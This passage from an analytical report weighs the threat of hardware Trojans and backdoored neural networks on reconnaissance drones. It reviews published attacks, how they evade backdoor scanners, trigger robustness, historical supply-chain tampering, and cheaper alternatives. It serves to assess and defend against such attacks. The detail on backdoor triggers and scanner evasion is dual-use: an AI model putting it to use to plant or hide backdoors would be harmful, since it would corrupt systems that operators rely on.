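Amgain and colleagues tested three types of network on four sets of images, always with a patch of 3 × 3 pixels. The table shows the share of patched images that got the attacker's label, first with the altered network alone and then with the tampered chip. The last column shows the largest drop in accuracy on ordinary images caused by the alterations, in percentage points. A range means that the results differed between types of network.

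| Images | Size in pixels | Network alone | One neuron, with chip | Three neurons, with chip | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 28 × 28 | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 0.4 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 32 × 32 | 0.0–0.2% | 100% | 96.8–97.0% | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 32 × 32 | 0.5–0.6% | 100% | 93.6–96.0% | 1.8 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 224 × 224 | 0.1% | 100% | 93.0–97.0% | 2.8 |

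The three-neuron version is slightly less reliable because its neurons can sit deeper in the network, where the patch affects them only indirectly. Accuracy on ordinary images was the same with and without the tampered chip, so the circuit can rarely, if ever, have switched on by mistake. But a customer who measured the network's ImageNet accuracy before and after the hardware company worked on it could notice the 2.8-point drop, from 71.6% to 68.8%, though they might well blame quantization.

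The attacker needs some ordinary images to set up the three-neuron version. In a test on CIFAR-10, five images gave a success rate of 70%, and 500 raised it to about 98%. Amgain and colleagues also tried a circuit that did nothing when only one of two patches was present but worked every time when both were. The same circuit could include a counter that keeps the Trojan inactive until the chip has processed a set number of images.

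### What model scanners look for

A model scanner is a program that checks a trained network for signs of a backdoor. Neural Cleanse, one of the best known, searches for a small pattern that makes the network give the same label to many different pictures. MNTD runs the network on a set of test inputs and passes the outputs to a second network, which classifies the first as clean or backdoored after training on examples of both. Amgain and colleagues ran both scanners on their altered networks, and neither flagged any of them.

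Neural Cleanse has little to find because the patch changes the label only when the network runs on the tampered chip. MNTD probably fails for a similar reason, since the altered network on its own behaves almost exactly like a clean one. But both scanners also missed DFBA, a conventional backdoor entirely in the weights, which Amgain and colleagues tested for comparison. Their failure to detect *HAMLOCK* could be at least partly due to weaknesses in the scanners.

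Two other tools, IBD-PSC and TED, give better evidence. They analyze how the network processes each picture to detect the ones that contain a trigger. A common measure for such tools is the AUC, the probability that a tool rates a random picture with the trigger as more suspicious than a random picture without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect tool scores 1. The two tools scored between 0.89 and 1 on DFBA, but between 0.47 and 0.51 on *HAMLOCK*'s altered networks. Moving half of the backdoor into the chip clearly caused this drop.

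Amgain and colleagues ran IBD-PSC and TED only on the network without the tampered chip, because both tools need access to the inside of the network, which the researchers consider impossible in practice once it runs on a finished device. They tested the complete system with STRIP and BBCaL, which need only the pictures and the resulting labels. These two tools scored between 0.37 and 0.60, and hardly any better on DFBA, with 0.63 at most. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* reports that the tools that inspect individual pictures catch the same trigger "almost every time" when it comes from an ordinary backdoor, but this is true of IBD-PSC and TED and not of STRIP and BBCaL.

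A scanner would find even less evidence of the attack by Warnecke and colleagues, because it would examine the developer's original network, with no weights changed.

### Knowledge, size and model updates

The attacker needs the same information for both attacks, but at different times. In the traffic-sign attack, the attacker gets a copy of the network only after the chip is made, and the copy alone isn't enough. Warnecke and colleagues had to do a good deal of reverse engineering to learn how Xilinx's software arranges the weights in its compiled files, and then in memory, before they could specify which weights the Trojan should replace.

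In *HAMLOCK*, the attacker has the weights from the start and can build the circuit around them. This is simplest for a chip that will only ever run one network, because the designer knows which part of the circuit computes which neuron. On a general-purpose chip like the QRB5165, the attacker must also ensure that the signalling neurons run on the tampered part of the chip. Amgain and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the compiler that assigns this work. Someone at the foundry who could alter the Black Widow's chip but not Qualcomm's software would lack that control.

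Both Trojans are small, but the published percentages are hard to compare. The 0.24% in the traffic-sign experiment refers to an FPGA circuit and includes memory for the replacement weights. The circuits in *HAMLOCK* need no such memory and would take up 71 square micrometres of silicon in the one-neuron version and 100 in the three-neuron version. The three-neuron circuit adds 0.10% to the area and 3.39% to the power of the smallest accelerator that Amgain and colleagues designed, but only about 0.004% to the area and 0.01% to the power of their largest. The paper's abstract mentions overheads "as low as 0.01%", which is the favourable end of this range.

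The accelerator behind the 3.39% figure uses only 0.7 milliwatts, and the three-neuron circuit adds 0.024 milliwatts. A processor that handles a drone's video uses thousands of times more power, so the same addition would be much harder to measure. For comparison, the playing-card Trojan, which its designers put on a real board, raised total power from 3.516 to 3.517 watts.

Even a light model update would switch off the circuit that Warnecke and colleagues built, because it becomes active only when the original network runs. They suggest that a less strict circuit could tolerate small changes, but they didn't build one. To test backdoors on updated networks, they trained three networks further for 20 rounds and inserted a backdoor after each round. The average success rates were between 79% and 92%, depending on the network and the method.

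The attack in *HAMLOCK* holds up better after a light update. Amgain and colleagues trained their altered networks further, or removed neurons that seemed to contribute little, as a cautious customer might do to remove a hidden backdoor. The one-neuron version still worked every time. The three-neuron version worked in 89.5% to 96.8% of cases outside MNIST, although the paper's text claims 100% "across all settings". Further training doesn't help much, even when the customer has examples of the patch, because the network already labels the patched pictures correctly and there is no error to correct.

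### How far the experiments go

All of these networks are image classifiers, whereas a drone runs a detector. The researchers also added their patches to the image files digitally. A drone's camera would capture a patch on a truck's roof at an angle and in changing light, and software would then shrink the frame before it reached the chip. A patch of 3 × 3 pixels could easily disappear in the process. None of the *HAMLOCK* tests involved a camera, and Warnecke and colleagues used one only to photograph stop signs without the patch.

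The test in *HAMLOCK* was also further from real hardware than the traffic-sign experiment. Amgain and colleagues synthesised their circuits, which means that design software translated them into logic gates and estimated their area and power, using a library for 45-nanometre chips, a generation from the late 2000s. Nobody manufactured the chip, so the success rates "with hardware" presumably come from simulation. The circuits also read 32-bit floating-point numbers, in which a separate group of bits, the exponent, gives the number's rough size. Most small accelerators work with 8-bit integers, which have no exponent, so the attack would need a different circuit to run on them.

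The paper's abstract calls the hardware Trojan "undetectable", but Amgain and colleagues did not test any hardware for Trojans. They considered two kinds of test and judged both impractical. They argue that feeding the chip test inputs would fail because a neural network has too many possible states for a tester to hit the right one by chance, and that normal differences between chips would hide the Trojan's extra power use. Both arguments are plausible, particularly for a large chip, but the experiments measured only how well the attack evades tools that examine networks and their outputs. One of the researchers, Swarup Bhunia, however, told Help Net Security that an effective defence was possible, with checks for tampering on the finished silicon and monitoring of the network's internal behaviour while it runs.

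Warnecke and colleagues write that detecting their Trojan is "hardly possible" because it changes the circuit very little and, they assume, the inspector has no untampered design for comparison. They consider it impractical to take the chip apart and reconstruct its circuit, although a state could afford to do so for a few samples. They also concede that someone could find a mismatch by running the same quantized network in software and comparing many of its outputs with the chip's.

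## From a wrong label to a wrong report in live video

A classifier gives each picture one label, so an attacker succeeds by changing that label. A detector proposes many boxes in every frame, and a false box must pass several filters before the operator sees it. Its score must exceed the software's minimum, it must remain after the clean-up of overlapping boxes, and it must recur in enough frames for the tracker to accept it.

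The clean-up step can undo a simple attack. In the earlier example, the software kept the truck's 0.72 box and deleted an overlapping one that scored 0.65. If a tampered chip cuts only the 0.72 score to nearly zero, the software keeps the 0.65 box instead, and the truck still appears on the screen. Ma, Li and colleagues (2022) write in *Dangerous Cloak* that hiding an object is hard mainly because the attacker has to suppress every box on it.

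Changing the class has a similar problem. Many detectors remove duplicate boxes separately for each class, so if the chip changes one of the two boxes to a car, the operator may see a truck and a car in the same spot. Inventing an object is easier at this stage because empty ground usually has no strong boxes to compete with the false one.

The circuit in *HAMLOCK* adds a fixed amount to a single score in a classifier, but a detector computes a car score for every cell of its grid. If the circuit raised all of these scores, it could relabel every truck and person in view as a car, which an operator would soon notice.

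### Four kinds of error

| Error | What the operator sees | Effect on the report |
|---|---|---|
| Missed object | A truck with no box | The count is too low, or the area seems empty |
| Wrong class | A box on the truck with the label "car" | The count is right, but the type of vehicle is wrong |
| Displaced box | A box that is shifted or the wrong size | The position or distance is wrong |
| Invented object | A box on empty ground | The count is too high, and people may go to check |

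A missed object is probably the hardest error for an operator to notice, because nothing on the screen draws attention to it, whereas an invented object comes with a box that shows the operator where to look.

A small shift in a box can move a target's calculated position by several metres. Suppose a drone 100 metres above flat ground calculates a truck's position from its own height and the direction of the box. If the truck appears 30° below the horizontal, it is 173 metres away along the ground. Moving the box up by 1°, or about 30 pixels in a frame 1,920 pixels wide that covers 60°, increases the calculated distance to 180 metres.

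*Bit Flip Induced Latency Attacks in Object Detection* (2025) studies attacks that delay a detector's results. It lists earlier attacks as making detectors miss objects, misclassify them or report objects that aren't there. On a drone, a late result would leave the bounding box trailing a moving truck.

### Experiments with backdoored detectors

Nearly all the evidence on detectors comes from experiments with backdoored models running on untampered chips. These experiments show which errors a detector can be made to produce, but not whether a malicious circuit in the chip could cause them.

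For displaced boxes, the main experiment concerns cars. Shahzad, Hanif and colleagues (2025), in *ShrinkBox*, attacked a driver-assistance system that has only a camera and judges the distance to other cars mostly from the size of their boxes. They approximate the relation as

$$d = \frac{k}{h} + c,$$

where $d$ is the distance, $h$ the height of the box, and $k$ and $c$ are constants fitted to the data. Cutting a box's area by 34% while keeping its shape reduces its height by 19%. If $c$ is zero, a car 30 metres away then seems to be 37 metres away.

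Shahzad and colleagues altered 4% of the suitable cars in the training data of YOLOv9m, a medium-sized detector. The trigger was a picture of a Pokéball in the middle of the car, 40% as high as the car's bounding box. On test pictures with the trigger, 96% of the detector's boxes were closer in height to the shrunken box than to the correct one.

The average distance error rose from 1.67 metres to as much as 5.51 metres, more than the length of a typical car. The 5.51-metre error seems to come from a detector trained with half of the suitable cars altered, but most detectors trained with 10% or 20% altered were also off by about 5 metres.

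Shahzad and colleagues report that the standard accuracy score hardly changes, even on pictures with the trigger, but they scored those pictures against the shrunken boxes. A box that has lost 34% of its area overlaps the correct one by 0.66. The score tests this overlap against ten limits, from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, so the shrunken box passes the four up to 0.65 and fails the other six. A tester who had the correct boxes and included pictures with the trigger would therefore see the score fall. A shrunken box would also affect a drone less than the car system if the drone measures distance with a laser, or calculates it from its height as in the example above.

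Ma and colleagues trained object detectors to miss people wearing a trigger, a blue cartoon-bear T-shirt that cost about $3.50 online. The training data included about 500 pictures in which the wearer had no bounding box. They then filmed volunteers with a phone. The table shows the share of frames in which the detector missed the wearer, averaged over the videos in each setting.

| Setting | Distance | YOLOv3 | YOLOv4 | CenterNet |
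|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors | 1–2 m | 90.5% | 94.7% | 100% |
| Corridor | up to 5 m | 98.1% | 100% | 91.4% |
| Camera moving around the person | up to 1 m | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Outdoors | up to 7 m | 99.3% | 99.4% | 98.4% |
| Car park entrance | up to 8 m | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Crowded basketball court | 1–10 m | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |

The backdoored detectors were about as accurate as clean ones on ordinary test pictures. YOLOv3, for example, had an average precision of 86.14% with the backdoor and 86.19% without it.

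The success rates count a frame as a success if no box overlapped the wearer by at least half, so a badly placed box also counted as a disappearance. In two videos, the detectors found the wearer again when the wearer faced away and the bear was out of sight. CenterNet still scored 100% in both, so the rates apparently leave out frames in which the bear was hidden. The table also excludes a video in which everyone walked away from the camera and the detectors missed nobody.

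The attack's success also depended on the type of detector. Altering the training data alone rarely worked on Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them. Success rates were usually below 5%. Ma and colleagues had to change the training process as well, which raised the average success rate to as much as 94%.

Research on backdoors in aerial images has mostly involved other tasks. *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform* (2022) covers networks that label a whole scene or assign a class to each pixel. Its trigger is an invisible change to the image file, so it could not be painted on an object such as a truck. The survey *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) mentions a backdoor in a group of drones, but it affects how the drones divide computing work and could exhaust their processors.

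No published hardware demonstration seems to have run an object detector on a drone. Warnecke, Amgain, Ahmed and their colleagues all used classifiers. Two other experiments involved drone electronics or drone pictures:

- Kwiat, Kulick and Ratazzi (2024), in *Propelling Innovation to Defeat Data-Leakage Hardware Trojans*, put Trojans in an FPGA that removed noise from a picture taken by a drone. The Trojans leaked the picture and did not label anything. The purpose was to test a defence that scrambles whatever leaks.
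- Almeida, Asif and colleagues (2024), in *Side-Channel-Driven Intrusion Detection System for Mission Critical Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, built a Trojan from ordinary logic chips and wired it between a drone's flight controller and its motors. It inverted the motor signals in roughly 3% to 6% of cycles, which made the drone crash in a simulator.

*DroneTROJAN* (Calzada, Awal and colleagues, 2026), a newer conference paper, also covers the design and impact of hardware Trojans in drones. Its keywords include drone security and the microelectronics supply chain, but not vision or object detection.

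### What altitude, angle and blur do to a trigger

Ma and colleagues filmed from 10 metres at most, but a reconnaissance drone is usually much farther from its subject. If a camera's frame is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 60°, a 30-centimetre logo facing the camera is about 50 pixels across at 10 metres and 5 at 100 metres. Shrinking the frame to a width of 640 pixels for the detector reduces those 5 pixels to fewer than 2. Zooming in restores the detail, but the camera then covers less ground, and the attacker does not control the zoom.

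The trigger's size in the picture affects how often it works, even when it is clearly visible. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained a backdoored detector with a 50 × 50 pixel trigger, always in the top left corner of the picture. The trigger worked in 87% of cases at that size, and less often when they made it larger or smaller.

The trigger's position mattered even more. Liu and colleagues trained four more detectors with triggers of 10 to 40 pixels in the same corner, then tried each trigger at 144 places across the picture. The average success rate was about 4%. Within 80 pixels of the corner, the average ranged from 13% for a 10-pixel trigger to 51% for a 50-pixel one.

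These figures are for simple backdoors. Liu and colleagues also propose one that is less affected by changes in size, position and viewing angle. Li, Zhai and colleagues (*Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, 2021) had already found that backdoors are far less effective when the trigger's location or appearance differs from what was used in training.

Viewing angle can hide the trigger completely, as it did when the volunteers walked away from the camera. A pattern on a truck's roof is easy to see from directly above but looks narrower as the drone moves to the side. From 30° above the horizontal, a flat roof looks half as deep as it does from overhead, and the truck's load or a branch may cover the part still visible.

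Blur has a less predictable effect. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) tested face recognisers with objects such as sunglasses and bandanas as triggers, and added blur, noise and JPEG compression to the test pictures. The two largest objects still worked well as triggers when the pictures were bad enough to reduce the recogniser's ordinary accuracy. Some smaller triggers became less effective as ordinary accuracy fell. An attacker using one of these would gain little from a very poor picture, but the drone's detector would no longer work properly for its operator either.

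Those faces filled much of the picture, but from a drone even a large trigger may cover only a few pixels. At the Black Widow's top speed of 18 metres per second, an exposure of a hundredth of a second blurs the image by the equivalent of 18 centimetres on the ground if the camera does not compensate. The 30-centimetre logo is 5 pixels wide from 100 metres, so the blur would span 3 pixels.

Compression matters less to a detector on the drone, which can process the frames before the software compresses them for the radio. The operator sees the compressed video, so a small pattern could affect the detector but be too faint for the operator to make out.

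The closest physical test using overhead images is *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, in which Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) placed printed patches on or near cars and significantly weakened a detector's ability to find the cars. These adversarial patches exploited weaknesses in an untampered network, not a backdoor. The researchers also studied lighting, weather and distance as obstacles to the attack. Their result shows that a printed pattern can affect a detector from above, but a backdoor's trigger might be easier or harder to recognise.

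### A tracker that takes the majority of five frames

Suppose a tracker gives a truck whichever label appears in at least three of the last five frames. Suppose also that a tampered chip gets each frame wrong with probability $p$, always with the same wrong label, and that the frames are independent. The probability that the majority is wrong is

$$P = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} p^k (1-p)^{5-k}.$$

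With $p = 0.7815$, the success rate in the traffic-sign experiment of Warnecke and colleagues, the three terms are 0.228, 0.408 and 0.292. They add up to 0.927, so the majority is wrong in about 93% of cases, compared with about 78% for a single frame. If the trigger is visible in only 30% of frames, again independently, $p$ falls to 0.3 × 0.7815 = 0.234 and the majority is wrong in about 9% of cases. These results are only illustrative, since nobody has measured the success rate on a drone.

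Frames of the same scene are not independent. At 25 frames per second, five frames take a fifth of a second, and the truck, the light and the viewing angle barely change in that time. A trigger that the chip detects in one frame is likely to work in the next, and one that is too blurred to detect will probably stay that way. In the extreme case, all five frames are right or wrong together, and the majority result is the same as the result from any single frame. The 93% then drops to 78%, and the 9% rises to 23%.

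A trigger may also be visible for one continuous stretch, for example while the drone passes over the truck's roof. If that stretch lasts 3 seconds of a 10-second pass, the majority is wrong about 93% of the time during those 3 seconds and right for the rest, so it is wrong for about 28% of the whole pass. The operator would see the label change from "truck" to "car" and back, which might prompt another look.

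A counter in the chip produces a different pattern of errors. Ahmed and colleagues tested one Trojan that altered every fifth result and another that altered the fifth and all later ones. The periodic version alters the result for only one of any five consecutive frames, so the majority vote would still be right if the other four results were. The persistent version would defeat the vote. In their test, it forced every later picture into the same class and cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 84% to 10%. An operator should notice this failure quickly.

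A tracker like Teledyne FLIR's can bridge a short gap in detection if it has already found the truck, but it has nothing to follow if the detector misses the truck from the start. The near-perfect disappearance rates in the T-shirt videos suggest that a detector could miss a truck from the start at close range, but Ma and colleagues did not add a tracker.

### What a person, a second sensor or a second drone could catch

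An operator who watches the video can catch a wrong class or an invented object by comparing the box with the picture, because the published attacks change the network's calculations but not the video. To catch a missed truck, the operator has to search the picture, which the detector was supposed to make unnecessary. On a chip like the Black Widow's, which also handles most of the video, a much more elaborate Trojan could in principle alter the picture as well.

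Hardly any evidence exists on how well people notice these errors. Shahzad and colleagues say that a box shrunk by 34% is difficult to spot, especially among many others, but they support this with example pictures rather than a test of how often people notice. A shrunken box on a moving vehicle in compressed video would probably be even harder to spot.

Some users never see the video. A soldier who receives a detection through ATAK may see only a symbol on a map. When a drone flies with its radio off, no operator checks its results until it reconnects or returns. Analysts can still correct the record after landing if the drone has saved the video.

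A second sensor helps most if it measures something the trigger does not affect and has its own processing. A laser rangefinder would reveal the error in a distance estimated from a shrunken bounding box. A thermal camera may not show a printed pattern, because the ink is often about as warm as the surface around it, so a thermal detector could still find the truck. But if the same tampered accelerator processes both images, a backdoor triggered by a counter can corrupt both results. Some systems combine the visible and thermal images in one network, which leaves no second result to compare.

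A second drone can view the truck from another side, where the trigger may be out of sight. It would then label the truck correctly even if it had the same Trojan, and the conflicting labels would give the operator a reason to check. Two drones with the same chip and network would probably make the same mistake if both were above the same roof pattern.

When a counter triggers the Trojan, the drones' launch times matter more than their viewpoints. If the count starts when the chip is switched on and the Trojan becomes active after twenty minutes, two drones launched ten minutes apart would give different results for ten minutes, after which both would be wrong. Using a different model of drone might not help, since the Black Widow and the X10D contain the same Qualcomm chip. However, replacement weights made for one drone's network should have no effect on a drone that runs a different network.

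## Known cases of tampered hardware, and easier ways to mislead a drone

Nobody has publicly documented a hardware backdoor in an inference accelerator in service, on a drone or elsewhere. Amgain and colleagues concede a "lack of widespread observation of incidents" for such chips and cite none. They argue the threat is realistic because researchers have found backdoors in other kinds of chip, including an FPGA sold for military use.

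How reassuring this is depends on the chance that someone would have found a Trojan if one existed. Suppose an analyst starts with a 10% belief that at least one tampered accelerator is in military service, and thinks there is a 20% chance that its discovery would by now be public. If $b$ is the initial belief and $d$ the chance of discovery, then the belief after hearing of no case is

$$\frac{b(1-d)}{b(1-d) + (1-b)} = \frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9} \approx 8.2\%.$$

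With a 90% chance of discovery, the result would be 1.1%. All these inputs are invented. The real chance of discovery is probably closer to the low figure, because few people take accelerators apart. Amgain and colleagues add that a Trojan active only under rare conditions would look like a random hardware glitch, so a military unit affected by one might just replace the part.

### What investigators have found in other hardware

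The cases below vary in strength of evidence and in how closely they resemble a tampered accelerator. The last two columns are judgements.

| Case | What was unusual | Evidence | Closeness to a tampered accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProASIC3 FPGA, 2012 | A hidden access function in the chip | Strong for the function, weak for sabotage | Moderate |
| Contactless cards, 2024 | A hidden access function in the chip | Strong for the function; purpose unknown | Low to moderate |
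| Server boards, 2018 | An alleged extra chip | Weak | Moderate, if true |
| Intercepted network equipment, 2013–14 | Altered firmware | Strong | Low to moderate |
| Pagers in Lebanon, 2024 | Hidden explosives | Very strong | Low |

The American company Actel launched the ProASIC3 chip in 2005, and Microsemi sold it after taking Actel over. The chip stores its configuration internally, and Actel advertised that nobody could read it back out. Skorobogatov and Woods (2012), in *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip*, reported a way to do so. They sent undocumented commands to the port engineers use to test the chip, and measured its power use as it responded. One command required a 128-bit key, which they recovered in about a day with their own measuring technique. They estimated that standard equipment would have needed about 2,000 years. The key let them read the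 configuration and rewrite protected memory. They found the same function in other Actel products.

The hidden function does not change the chip's results, so it is not a hardware backdoor in the narrow sense used here. But someone who can rewrite an FPGA's configuration can add a Trojan to it. Skorobogatov and Woods found through internet searches that military products used the ProASIC3 for guidance and flight control, among other things.

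Microsemi disputed the claim that the function was a backdoor. In a statement quoted in eeNews Europe's *Microsemi tackles FPGA security worries*, the company said it had disabled its internal test facility in all shipped chips, and that once a customer had programmed a chip, only that customer's passcode could open the facility. It denied that any designed feature could get round the customer's security. New Electronics' *Microsemi reacts to ProASIC3 FPGA backdoor claim* reports that the company also said it could not verify the findings because the researchers had not been in contact.

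Skorobogatov writes in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research* that Microsemi later reviewed the findings with the researchers and confirmed that they had found the factory test interface. The company's main remaining defence is the passcode, which Skorobogatov and Woods say they also extracted.

Early headlines blamed China, where the chip was supposedly made. Skorobogatov says the researchers never claimed that China had inserted anything, but they call the backdoor deliberate because they found traces of it in the design software that Actel gave its customers. This suggests that Actel's engineers added it, since a saboteur would have had little reason to document it there. In Scientific American's *Researchers Discover Hacker-Ready Computer Chips*, John Villasenor thought a state might have requested the backdoor, or that it might have resulted from carelessness, for example if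 an engineer added it for testing and never expected anyone to find it.

"Military chip" also sounds more dramatic than it is, because Actel's military version had passed tests at military temperatures, from −55 to 125 °C, but was not specially designed to protect secrets (The Register, 2012). SecurityWeek reported that some people doubted the finding because nobody else had made it and the researchers wanted to sell their scanning technique. This commercial interest is a good reason to be careful with their broader warnings, such as that of a worm that reprograms chips over the internet, but it matters less for whether the function exists, if Microsemi did confirm the interface.

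The second case involves the MIFARE Classic, a contactless card that hotels and others use for access. Quarkslab's *MIFARE Classic static encrypted nonce and backdoors* (2024) describes a hidden command in the FM11RF08S, a compatible chip that Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics released in 2020. The command accepts one secret key, which is the same on every card of that type. Anyone who knows this key and has the card for a few minutes can work out all the keys that the card's owner has set.

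Quarkslab, a security company, added its tools to a public project so other researchers can repeat the tests. It is still unclear who put the command there, and why. In *MIFARE Classic*, the full paper on the research, Teuwen (2024) traces a similar function in an earlier Fudan chip back to at least 2007. The key for that chip also works on old cards from two European companies, NXP and Infineon. Some of the NXP cards seem to date from 1998 to 2001, which a Chinese plot would not easily explain. Fudan may have copied the function along with the rest of an older design, but Teuwen does not reach a conclusion.

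A card chip only guards a few keys and runs no neural network, but a hidden function in a card chip, as in an AI accelerator, can spread widely without the buyers knowing. Teuwen found the Fudan cards in hotels across the US, Europe and India, and thinks many customers don't realise who made the chips they bought.

### An alleged chip and two proven operations

In October 2018, Bloomberg reported that Chinese spies had added chips to server motherboards from the American company Supermicro, and that Amazon had discovered this in 2015. According to EnterpriseTech's *Supermicro* (2018), Bloomberg described a microchip "not much bigger than a grain of rice" that was not in the boards' original design. The Next Web (2018) quotes Bloomberg as saying that Supermicro servers could be found in the CIA's drone operations, but the quoted passage did not say that anyone had found a tampered board there.

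By the next day, Amazon, Apple and Supermicro had all denied the story (Sverdlik, 2018, *AWS, Apple, Supermicro Attack Bloomberg’s Spy Chip Report*). Apple (2018) said it had investigated each time Bloomberg contacted it over the previous year and had found no evidence. According to Business Insider (2018), no other reporters could confirm the allegations, and Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said he had seen no evidence either. Bloomberg stood by its report.

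Supermicro (2018) then told customers that an outside firm had tested a representative sample of its motherboards, including the type pictured in the article, and found no malicious hardware. Menn (2018), in *Super Micro says review found no malicious chips in motherboards*, identified the firm as Nardello and noted that Supermicro had commissioned the review. Even a fairly chosen sample can miss a targeted attack. If one board in 1,000 were tampered with, a random sample of 100 would contain no tampered board about 90% of the time ($0.999^{100} \approx 0.905$).

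The lack of a physical example is more damaging to the story. Schneier (2018), in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, considered such an attack plausible but did not believe this one had happened. He argued that if someone had put malicious chips on large numbers of motherboards, a photograph of one would already have appeared. Eight years after the report, nobody has publicly shown a tampered board. The case is therefore weak evidence that anyone has carried out such an attack.

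There is much better evidence of tampering during shipping. Documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden describe how the agency's staff intercepted servers and routers on their way to surveillance targets, installed implants, and sent the equipment on. The implants were in the firmware, software stored in a device's own memory chips, so they did not require any change to the circuits. Some could survive a reinstallation of the operating system. These operations show that a state will intercept and alter equipment in transit when it knows the buyer.

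The attack in Lebanon shows how much control a state can gain over a supply chain. On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers that the armed group Hezbollah had distributed to its members exploded, and walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The blasts killed dozens of people, including children, and injured thousands. Lebanese authorities concluded that someone had planted explosives in the devices before they reached the country. According to later news reports, the explosive in the pagers was inside their battery packs. In November 2024, Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu acknowledged approving the pager operation.

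Some of the supply chain is still unclear. The pagers carried the brand of Gold Apollo, a Taiwanese company, which said a Hungarian firm had made them under licence. The Hungarian government said this firm was only an intermediary with no factory in the country.

The pager case shows that some attackers have the motive and patience to prepare ordinary-looking devices for a known customer and leave them in use for months. It is not evidence that a Trojan in an accelerator would work, because no chip in the pagers had to produce a false result. The attackers could use the method only once, because after the first explosions anyone with a similar device had reason to get rid of it.

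### The cheaper choices

Schneier's second objection to the Bloomberg story was that there are "easier, more effective, and less obvious ways" to put backdoors in network equipment. The objection is even stronger for drones, because an attacker can also mislead a drone by changing what is in front of its camera. The grades in this table are rough judgements based on how each method works.

| Method | Cost | Access needed | Reach | Persistence | Deniability |
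|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered accelerator | Very high | The chip's design or production, and often the network or the drone | Potentially every drone with the chip | Until someone replaces the chip | High until someone finds the circuit |
| Compromised software | Low to moderate | A developer, supplier or update system | Every drone that installs it | Usually until a clean reinstallation | Moderate; it leaves files to examine |
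| Poisoned model | Low to moderate | The training data or training process | Every drone that runs the network | Until someone replaces the network | Fairly high; it can resemble a training error |
| Decoys | Low for each object | None | Any observer who sees them | Until someone recognises them | Low |
| Camouflage | Low | None | Any observer using the sensors it works against | Until the object moves or another sensor finds it | Low |
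| Jamming | Moderate | A transmitter within range | Drones in the area that depend on the signal | While the transmitter operates | Low; receivers can locate it |

A good decoy, such as an inflatable tank, can fool the detector, the operator and an analyst who later reviews the recording. None of the published chip attacks can fool people, because they leave the video unchanged. Decoys also work on every model of drone, whatever chip it uses. An army cannot easily deny using them, but that hardly matters in wartime, when armies expect decoys and the law of war permits them.

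A hardware Trojan could cost far more than decoys. The NSA guide described earlier treats up to 50 person-years as the work of a large team. At an assumed $200,000 per person-year, that work would cost $10 million, not counting chips or access to the supply chain. If a convincing decoy costs $10,000 (also an assumption), the same money buys 1,000 of them. A state might pay for a Trojan that could affect a whole fleet of drones, but not to protect a few dozen vehicles.

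An attacker who wants false labels also has easier ways to get them. Warnecke and colleagues cite earlier research that hid backdoors in the software that compiles a network, in the quantization step and in the program that runs the finished network. Ma and colleagues made detectors overlook people wearing a particular T-shirt by changing the training, without altering any chip. Each of these attacks requires access to somebody's computers or data, but a drone maker's suppliers may be easier to break into than a chip's production.

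Some attacks that don't require tampering during manufacture are still difficult. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain parts of a computer's memory so often that bits in neighbouring parts flip, which can alter a network's weights. Warnecke and colleagues point out that the attacker needs access to the memory, and they cite a study that found a single flip can take days. Small drones rarely fly for more than an hour or so, so Rowhammer is a poor substitute for a hardware Trojan.

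Jamming can stop a drone's report from reaching the ground, but the operator usually knows that the link is down. The detector on board also keeps working, so a drone that returns safely can deliver what it recorded. Camouflage would be more useful for making the other side believe that a road is empty.

### What the chip offers in return

An attacker's best reason to use a chip implant is that, in an ASIC, it survives any change of software or network. Removing it would mean making new chips and installing them in the drones, which is slow and expensive when thousands of aircraft use the same processor. Similarly, Skorobogatov says that changes to products in the field could make an attack on the ProASIC3 slower and more expensive, but that only a new chip design could remove the weakness.

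An attacker can also leave implants unused in many devices until they are needed, as Warnecke and colleagues suggest for cars. Amgain and colleagues describe a trigger that stays inactive through all testing and takes effect after months of operation in a military system. Investigators would then have to rule out an ordinary failure before they could suspect sabotage.

The ProASIC3 and the Fudan cards make this more believable. The ProASIC3 had been on sale for about seven years before Skorobogatov and Woods published their finding, and Fudan's hidden function had been in circulation for at least 17 years before Teuwen published his. Both functions responded to commands that an outsider could try one after another, and a Trojan that reacts only to a certain pattern deep inside a neural network should be harder to find that way. But small teams found both functions without help from the manufacturers,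 so an attacker can't count on a backdoor staying secret forever.

Persistence is of limited value for precise attacks, however, because a new network can disable them even though the circuit is still there. A crude payload that makes the accelerator fail or give bad results after a certain date would survive that change, because it does not depend on the network. But operators would notice it quickly, and jamming or a software attack could do most of what it does more easily. Its main advantage is that it could strike many drones at once, far from any transmitter.

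That exception could matter to a state preparing for a war that may be years away. Decoys and jammers have to be in the right place at the right time, and a routine update may remove a software implant before the war starts, but a circuit in a common chip would still be there. The state would risk discovery for all of those years, since every copy of the chip is physical evidence against its supplier, and the investment might yield only one surprise, as in Lebanon.

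Better software security would also make hardware Trojans more attractive by comparison. If drone makers sign their updates, check their training data and compare model files regularly, the cheap attacks become harder while the cost of a Trojan stays about the same. Attackers have little reason to tamper with the chip when a programme's software security is weak.

A Trojan that makes one type of small reconnaissance drone mislabel trucks seems unlikely at present. The attacker would need rare access and a stable neural network, and would still have to fool anyone watching the video. Covering the trucks with a tarpaulin and branches might achieve the same result. A crude implant in a processor that many military systems share seems more plausible, as does a swapped FPGA configuration on boards whose buyer the attacker knows. No one can responsibly estimate how likely either is, because there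 are no confirmed cases and very few people are looking for them.

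## Checking the chip's design before it is made

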